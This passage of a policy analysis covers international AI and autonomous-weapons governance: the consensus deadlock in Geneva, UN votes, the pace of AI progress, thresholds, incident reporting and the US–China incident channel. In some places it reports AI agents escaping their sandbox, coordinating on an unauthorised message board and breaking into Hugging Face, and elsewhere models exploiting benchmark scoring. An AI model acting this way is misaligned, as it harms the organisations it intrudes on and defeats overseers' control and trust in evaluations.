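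Limited meeting time, as well as the consensus rule, slowed the talks. The experts met for only ten days in 2026, in two sessions. The parties had fixed those dates at an annual meeting in 2025 that lasted 31 minutes, according to the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will. A group led by Ireland later proposed 25 days of negotiation in a single year. With more meeting time, the parties would have learned sooner whether an agreement was possible, though Russia would not have changed its position.

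### What the large powers wanted

The United States argues that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each state should apply it to its own forces. Pentagon policy, revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders wide discretion. Under Donald Trump, the government has shifted its emphasis to building the weapons faster. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a 2025 security strategy in which the United States promises dominance in autonomous weapons, followed by a Pentagon memo on AI acceleration in January 2026.

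Russia also considers existing law sufficient. It has opposed a new treaty throughout and insists on keeping the subject inside the convention, where it can block any decision. A state in this position risks little by demanding inclusive talks by consensus.

In 2018 China called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them very narrowly. The definition covered only weapons that work without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started and can learn in ways people did not expect. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so such a ban would restrict China little.

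India has called a binding treaty premature and, like Russia, prefers to keep the talks inside the convention. Pakistan has long wanted a treaty. More than 40 states, including Pakistan, France and Germany, backed a joint working paper on the experts' text published by the United Nations (2025). The United States, Russia, China and India are not listed among them.

All four have practical reasons for caution. According to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma" because governments want responsible limits on military AI but fear that a less careful enemy would exploit them. The fear is reasonable in a war like the one in Ukraine, where Russia jams the radio links that drones depend on, and a drone that can finish its attack without a link has an obvious advantage.

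### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh ran from 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva. It was the natural time to move from expert discussions to negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement, but the experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch, admitted in March that governments would realistically miss it (Al-Monitor, 2026). In a video message to the conference, Guterres called for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

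Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. By midweek, close to 100 states were in support, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), also puts support at about 100 and lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules.

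Løvold's account of the closed meetings makes it possible to follow the text as it changed:

| When | Text under discussion | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The one-year deadline that a dozen states wanted |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" proposed as an alternative to "negotiate" | A firm commitment to negotiate |
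| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law | New rules, except "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The form of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any statement that the result would bind |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate" | Negotiation, and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

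The words Guterres had asked for were among the last to be removed. Russia had objected to them and to "negotiate", and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Supporters kept making concessions because they feared leaving with nothing. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters on the Friday.

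The conference ended shortly before five on Saturday morning. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. A law professor's summary, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), is more accurate.

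Nakamitsu had a point, because the 2023 mandate was to work on elements of an instrument and the new one is to work on the instrument itself. This is a small advance for three years of talks, and any of the 128 parties can still block the next step.

It is also hard to tell how much opposition there was, because one objection is enough to block consensus and the other states never have to reveal what they would have done. Reuters, the Associated Press and Løvold all name Russia and the United States as obstacles in November, and none of them names China. China may have been ready to accept more than Russia was, or it may have let Russia take the blame.

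### The General Assembly's votes

States' positions are easier to see in the General Assembly, where they vote. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against, China abstained and the United States voted in favour. The committee approved a second resolution in 2024 by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, and a third in 2025 by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States joined Russia in voting against the third. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in favour in 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

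These majorities are very large, but the resolutions require little. In the first, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second led to informal consultations in New York. In the third, resolution 80/57, the Assembly called on the convention's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations", which left the work in the forum where Russia could block it.

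Votes on related subjects suggest that resolutions get less support the closer they come to interests governments consider vital. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in 2025 the First Committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions. A resolution on the risks of AI in the command of nuclear weapons passed by only 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Many states willing to discuss military AI in general apparently preferred not to take a position on nuclear weapons, on which their own or an ally's defence may depend.

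The difference between 163 votes in New York and about 100 supporters in Geneva is also partly because many UN members do not belong to the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that have supported a binding instrument at some point, about two-thirds of the UN's membership.

### Going ahead by majority

The states that want a treaty do not have to wait for Russia. One option, according to Stop Killer Robots, is Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties, at least 65, can have a negotiating conference convened. States outside the convention could also attend. By August, 66 parties had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That would be just enough, but some of them might hesitate to go ahead over American and Russian objections. The conference would also have to decide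 how to adopt a text, and Russia would probably demand consensus there too.

Governments could also negotiate through the General Assembly, which Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes as more flexible than the convention. Or willing governments could negotiate on their own, as they did for the landmine ban.

Voting can save a lot of time. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, including Russia, China and India. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia and India have not joined, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

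However, a vote cannot make a reluctant state join a treaty. In 1996 India blocked the treaty banning all nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body in Geneva. The General Assembly adopted it within weeks by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can take effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. India, one of the 44, never signed, and the treaty is still not in force. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has no such list, so it could take effect in 2021 even though no nuclear-armed state had joined.

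A treaty on autonomous weapons adopted by majority would probably be closer to the landmine ban. Many of its members would be countries that could otherwise build or buy the weapons, so it would restrain what some countries do and shrink the market. It would also give lawyers, soldiers and voters in other countries a standard to cite. But countries that border Russia might refuse to join, or leave once they felt threatened, as several European states have begun to leave the landmine treaty. The countries most likely to use autonomous weapons on a large scale would be the hardest to persuade to join.

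### Whether the rule or the major powers caused the failure

In 1995, parties to the same convention, working under the same rule, adopted a protocol prohibiting laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had used them widely. The ICRC cites it as proof that preventive regulation can work. The United States dropped its opposition to a ban that year, which allowed the parties to agree. Blinding lasers had modest military value, and armies kept the lasers they needed for aiming and measuring distance. Autonomous weapons could have much more military value, so governments have a stronger reason to refuse a ban.

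The convention has achieved little since. In 2003 the parties adopted a protocol that deals mostly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war, but it did not ban any weapon that a major power wanted to keep. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, is therefore slightly too harsh in saying that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years.

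The A Coruña summit on military AI did not require consensus, so no government could block the text for the others. The United States and China still declined to endorse it.

A different voting rule would probably not have produced a treaty that the United States and Russia accepted, because both were reluctant to have one. But the consensus rule does explain why about 100 states that wanted a treaty have spent years without one, even among themselves. Those states are partly responsible, because they could have moved to another forum after 2021. They stayed largely because they wanted the major powers in the treaty, and each new mandate gave them some reason to hope.

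Leaving the consensus forum would achieve less for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons. Dozens of countries can build or buy an armed drone, so a treaty among 100 countries would bind many possible users. Very few countries have a laboratory that can train a frontier model. A majority of the General Assembly could adopt rules for these laboratories without either of the two governments that have power over most of them.

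## Whether international agreement is too slow for AI

The speed of diplomacy varies widely. Governments wrote a treaty on nuclear accidents in five months but took about 12 years to write the one banning chemical weapons. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, an obvious example for anyone who thinks diplomacy is too slow for AI, have lasted 12 years without producing a treaty. The speed of AI development also varies, partly because companies and governments can change it.

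### How fast AI is improving

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely used measure of AI progress called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to a review of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people to attempt the tasks, averaged the times of those who succeeded and gave the same tasks to AI models. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, reached nearly two hours.

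METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, but recent progress has been faster. In January 2026, METR cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, according to the post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the estimate was about 129 days by October, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158.

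During a ten-year negotiation, the horizon would double about 17 times at the old rate of once every seven months, and about 28 times at once every 129 days. The uncertainty in METR's estimate puts the second figure anywhere from 23 to 35. During a five-month negotiation, the horizon would double less than once at the old rate and slightly more than once at the 129-day rate. Governments in Geneva have just given themselves two years to work on autonomous weapons, long enough for nearly six doublings at the 129-day rate.

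These figures show only that a rule written around today's models could apply to very different ones by the time it took effect. They are not forecasts. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, can complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours. After 28 more doublings, that would be more than 350,000 years, a length with little practical meaning.

The measure is also becoming less reliable as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that there are few very long tasks, and that researchers have often guessed how long a person would need for them. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* warned that the tests would soon be unable to give any estimate for the best models. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16%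 of the runs first counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the models had exploited the scoring.

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would leave out much of what matters to a diplomat, including how dangerous a model is, how well its safeguards work and how quickly armies and hospitals adopt it. The measure covers software tasks and is based on a 50% success rate. A doubling of the horizon does not halve the value of a rule, and it hardly reduces the value of some rules.

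### Slow and fast agreements

The table applies METR's current rate to five past decisions, to show how much AI could change during negotiations of the same length.

| Decision | Starting point | Adopted or signed | Took effect | Time to adoption | Doublings at 129 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group, March 1980 | Text agreed September 1992 | April 1997 | 12.5 years | 35 |
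| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Geneva talks, October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 4.8 years | 13 |
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Political promise, September 2024 | August 2025 | August 2025 | 11 months | 2.6 |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 5 months | 1.2 |
| Security Council Resolution 1373 on terrorism | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 28 September 2001 | Immediately | 17 days | 0.1 |

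The Chemical Weapons Convention took a long time largely because it requires so much of its members. They had to destroy their stockpiles and let international inspectors into military sites and private chemical plants. The United States proposed inspections at short notice in 1984, but the Soviet Union accepted the idea only in 1987. Until 1991 the United States also wanted to keep a small reserve of chemical weapons. After negotiators agreed on a text, it took more than four years for enough countries to ratify it.

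The Chemical Weapons Convention was still worth having. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, under international supervision. The convention has not ended the use of chemical weapons, since Syria used them after joining. But a quick treaty without inspections would hardly have achieved as much.

The nuclear accident convention requires much less. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Government experts met in Vienna in July and finished a draft in about four weeks. Governments adopted it on 26 September, and the Soviet Union, the United States and China signed that day. The convention came into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

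If a nuclear accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety, the convention requires the government to immediately notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that could be affected. The government must say when and where the accident happened and what kind it was. The convention created no inspectors or penalties.

### Why some agreements were fast

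A shared shock clearly helped after Chernobyl. Fallout had reached much of Europe, so many governments had an immediate interest in a warning system, and the Soviet Union had an embarrassing failure to make up for. But a shock was not enough in other cases. Iraq killed thousands of Kurds with poison gas at Halabja in 1988, and the chemical weapons talks still took another four years. The gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984 also killed thousands, but the gas did not drift into another country, and governments did not adopt a global convention on preventing major industrial accidents until 1993.

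The accident convention also had a narrow purpose. Reporting an accident can embarrass a government but does not require it to close a reactor. The drafters made reporting voluntary for accidents involving nuclear weapons, which removed an obvious objection from the nuclear powers. They could also build on guidelines for reporting accidents that the IAEA had published in 1985, and this kind of early work can save months after a crisis.

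Disputes over verification can hold up an agreement for years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a nuclear test ban for nearly five years but repeatedly failed to agree on how to inspect for underground explosions. In July 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, they dropped underground tests from the proposed ban and finished the treaty in under two weeks. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory.

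These quick agreements left gaps, however. The 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground tests, and the nuclear powers continued them for decades. Resolution 1373 ordered every state to cut off money to terrorists but did not define terrorism, so governments were free to apply the label to their opponents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied having had an accident there. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents may not have required a report, because the amounts in Europe were harmless, and it gave other governments no right to inspect the site.

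The narrowness of the duty seems to have mattered more than the shock, although there are too few cases to prove it. Governments could therefore agree on reporting AI incidents much faster than on limits to training. The escapes of summer 2026 crossed borders, as fallout did, and a reporting duty would not stop anyone from building a model. The United States and China agreed to set up their incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Limits on training are more like the chemical weapons ban, because they would restrict valuable work and require inspectors in private companies.

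AI incidents are harder to detect from outside than nuclear accidents. Sweden could measure radiation from Chernobyl on its own soil, but a company that suffers an intrusion may not know that an AI agent did it, or whose agent it was. A duty to report AI incidents would therefore depend more on the honesty of the country where the developer is based.

### The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

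The UN has already created two permanent bodies on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN members promised both in the Global Digital Compact, a general agreement on technology adopted in September 2024. They then negotiated the details for 11 months. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote.

The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American government had let the founding resolution pass, but its later objection could not stop the appointments because they needed only a majority. The members serve as individual scientists, not as representatives of their governments.

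The Panel had less than five months to prepare before the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the Panel published a preliminary report there on the risks and opportunities of AI, with evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. At the same meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a network for building AI expertise, a global AI fund and an initiative on the environmental effects of AI. Hickok and colleagues treat this as growing agreement around human rights, but they work for an organisation that had proposed such a panel, which may make them view it more favourably.

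These results are respectable for a first year, but most have little to do with losing control of frontier AI. The Panel came closer in September, when it published a brief on AI agents. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the brief described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before attacking Hugging Face. The brief appeared about two months after the attack.

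Creating the Panel took much longer than using it. Nearly two years, or five doublings of METR's time horizon, passed between the 2024 promise to create it and its first report. Once appointed, the scientists could study a new kind of incident within a single season. The difference is a good argument for creating institutions before they seem urgent.

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make rules for developers. The Panel assesses research for governments but may not tell them which policies to adopt, and it cannot force companies to hand over records. Governments use the Dialogue to compare policies and discuss cooperation, and its co-chairs summarise the discussion. Both deal only with civilian AI. They could supply evidence and definitions for a later agreement, but other institutions would have to negotiate and enforce it.

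### Rules that age and rules that last

The number of doublings during a negotiation shows how much AI may change, but a rule can survive a great deal of change if its wording does not depend on current technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, prohibits any toxic chemical made or kept as a weapon, including chemicals nobody had invented in 1992. It also lists particular chemicals for inspectors to monitor, and those lists do depend on current technology.

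In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals did not include Novichok agents, but its general ban on chemical weapons already covered them. Members agreed to add them to the lists in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

Computing-power thresholds are the part of AI rules most likely to become outdated. Legislators often use the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model to decide whether it needs extra scrutiny. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by a Geneva security institute, finds reference points near 10²⁶ operations in South Korean rules and a Chinese framework, and a comparable threshold in an American draft law. It recommends a common international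 range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with tests of what models can do and reviewed as methods improve.

Five months later, Anthropic's chief science officer showed how quickly such a threshold can become outdated. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule based on this number alone would not have covered those models.

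The problem grows as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a fifth as many operations to train an equally capable model. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would then take 4 × 10²⁴ in 2028. That is below the European Union's stricter threshold of 10²⁵, above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an online discussion of Anthropic's disclosure, argues that this is bad news for any international agreement that depends on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon train dangerous models. The concern is reasonable. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a data centre with 81,000 of them, Huawei's estimated capacity at Horinger, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need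 about ten months.

In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more. A threshold may therefore still catch the largest training runs. It is better for deciding whom to inspect first than for testing whether a model is safe.

A duty to report incidents should go out of date more slowly, because it can cover an escape regardless of how many operations were used to train the model. But a badly written reporting requirement can fail immediately. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. KQED's *How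 OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

After the failure, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the state published recommendations for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law, but California moved from the attack to a detailed proposal in four months.

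An international definition could avoid SB 53's mistake by covering any case in which an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. GCSP suggests including stolen model parameters, serious loss of control and autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, with a deadline of about 72 hours. "Harm" would also need a definition, since Hugging Face lost time and its security was compromised, but nobody died.

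A duty to keep humans in command does not depend on any particular technology, but it can become a formality as machines act faster. Negotiators could add a requirement that the person in command has enough time and information to refuse. Armies would resist that requirement more than they would resist the general principle.

Rules can also come too early. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act quickly may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A treaty makes this dilemma worse because it is harder to amend than a national law. That favours starting with duties that produce evidence, such as reporting, and setting technical limits in rules that governments can easily change.

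### Tacit acceptance

Shipping law offers a way to do this. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea sets rules on matters such as fire protection and lifeboats. Its 1960 version required two-thirds of the parties to expressly approve an amendment. Governments were slow to complete the paperwork, and amendments from the late 1960s and early 1970s never took effect.

The 1974 version began counting a government's silence as acceptance instead of refusal. Under this procedure, called tacit acceptance, a change to most of the technical rules takes effect on a fixed date after a committee adopts it, unless enough governments object. Objections block a change if they come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Governments normally have at least a year to object, and the change takes effect six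 months after that period ends.

After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this procedure to tighten security on ships and in ports. They adopted the new rules in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004. That is fast for a change affecting ports worldwide, but long enough for more than four doublings at METR's current rate.

The Montreal Protocol allows faster changes. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, provided the majority includes most developing members and most of the others. The new limits bind every member, normally six months after formal notice. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

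An AI treaty could set out general duties in its main text and put computing thresholds and lists of dangerous capabilities in an annex amended by tacit acceptance, meaning that changes take effect unless enough governments object. The hardest part would be deciding whose objections count. If governments copied the shipping rule but measured computing power instead of tonnage, the United States could block any change alone, but China could not. China would be very unlikely to accept that, and letting either country block changes would bring back the veto.

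Objectors could exempt themselves from a change without blocking it for everyone else. The rules could then still be updated, though the exempt country might be the United States or China, the two that matter most. Tacit acceptance can also only update an existing treaty, so it does not help persuade rivals to sign one in the first place.

### Whether AI could wait for diplomacy

The pace of AI progress has changed before, although people who argue that diplomacy is too slow treat it as something governments can only react to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its index of AI capabilities sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time that developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecasts that the gains will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of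 training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

Developers can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Six weeks is about a third of METR's doubling time, so the delay gives engineers some time but would do little for treaty negotiations.

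On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a more lasting measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI said shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and that its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

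OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on 22 November that laboratories stop at a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

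A perplexity limit would stay useful longer than a computing threshold because it measures a result, so it would still apply to a developer who finds a more efficient method. But perplexity is easier to hide than computing use, which governments can estimate from outside. Satellite images don't show perplexity, so outsiders would need access to the model or would have to trust the developer.

Different companies' scores are also hard to compare because their models divide text into pieces, called tokens, differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two equally good models each have 12 bits of uncertainty about the same sentence. If one divides the sentence into four tokens, it has 3 bits per token and a perplexity of 2³, or 8. If the other uses six tokens, it has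 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4. Measuring uncertainty per character on the same text would fix this, but developers would have to keep that text out of their training data.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan published the company's record of pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit: loss misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily manipulate it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Developers measure loss before the reinforcement learning stage, so a laboratory could stop just short of the limit and then keep making the same model more capable.

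Two fierce competitors had exchanged sensitive data and a serious criticism within a fortnight, much faster than governments usually do, but they had not agreed on anything binding. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Competition law could also be an obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

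A government could impose a limit instead. California's recommendations include a power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue that it is too early to give up on policy, although they report that by some estimates AI could train its own successors without human help as early as summer 2027. Britain will not host the G20 summit until November 2027. If those estimates are right, national and state governments would have to act first, because only they already have laws and regulators in place.

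How much time a slowdown could provide depends on how close competitors are, and the American lead over China is probably no more than a year. Governments wrote the nuclear accident convention in five months, so a pause of that length could be enough for an agreement on reporting incidents, but not for anything like the Chemical Weapons Convention. Keeping a 12.5-year negotiation within five doublings would require the doubling time to rise from 129 days to two and a half years, and no unilateral pause could sustain that.

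A pause could make diplomacy slower. If only American laboratories stopped, and could not restart until governments had agreed, China would have a reason to prolong the talks while its laboratories caught up. A fixed end date would reduce that incentive, but it would let opponents of any agreement wait for the pause to expire. A limit that applied to both countries during the talks would avoid both problems, though the two governments would first have to agree on the limit and on how to check compliance.

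## Agreements among a few states, including the US–China incident channel

Each powerful state that joins talks on AI rules makes a rule more valuable, but it can also block the rule. This is a problem for anyone who believes both that the rules need the principal rivals and that consensus is too slow. The usual solution is a small-group agreement, in which a few states with the most influence over a matter go ahead without universal membership. The United States and China began to build one on AI in the same week as the Security Council session of 23 September 2026.

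### What a smaller group gains

Negotiating in a small group prevents governments without a frontier AI laboratory from blocking a text on frontier AI, but the governments with the most reason to object still take part.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented examples, that two rivals each have a 40% chance of blocking a rule, 126 other states each have a 1% chance, and the yearly risk of an AI disaster with no rule is 8.8%. The average benefit of each approach is its chance of success multiplied by how much it would reduce that risk if it succeeded.

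| Who negotiates | Chance of agreement | Yearly risk if they agree | Average fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 states, by consensus | 10% | 2.2% | 0.7 points |
| The two rivals alone | 36% | 3.0% | 2.1 points |
| Willing states without the rivals | 100% | 8.1% | 0.7 points |

An agreement between the two rivals alone would achieve about three times as much as either alternative, because most of the risk comes from them. But this assumes that they would accept the same strict rule. If they would cut their own risks only from 4% to 3%, and were no more likely to agree on that, the average benefit would be 0.7 points, the same as for the alternatives.

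Governments can combine these approaches. If willing states adopted the rule first and the rivals followed, the risk would fall to 2.2%.

Two governments can also bargain in private and trade a concession on one subject for one on another. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, said that Washington and Beijing might start with farm trade because it is easier than AI or chips, and use early results to build trust (quoted in Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

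### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, but they signed no agreement. The promise was easy to make because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. It doesn't address AI systems that inform the decision, and a system that wrongly reports incoming missiles could mislead the person making it. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to see how much they rely on AI.

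American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. They held no second round before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Trump and Xi did not agree to restart talks until they met in Beijing in May 2026. Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how much the new channels would achieve. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first between the two countries on AI under Trump.

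Those talks took place in New York on 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke for the United States, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

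Because the negotiators are trade officials, they can link AI to tariffs and chips, which gives each side something to offer. But they are not specialists in AI safety, and a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks. The US–China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

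In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Exchanging good practice is compatible with that reluctance, since neither country would have to adopt what it learned.

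### Where the two governments' accounts differ

The White House and the Chinese government used different names for the technology. The White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also attributes this claim to the White House. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

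The difference in wording could matter, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing escape could say that the model was not a superintelligence. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and no system involved in the incidents of summer 2026 was that capable. The Trump administration uses the word for AI in general, so the administration probably means the channel to cover ordinary models too.

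Bessent also described a broader agenda than China did. He listed testing before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Associated Press described the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. China may have agreed to Bessent's agenda in private, but it has not publicly committed to it.

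### What the incident channel leaves undefined

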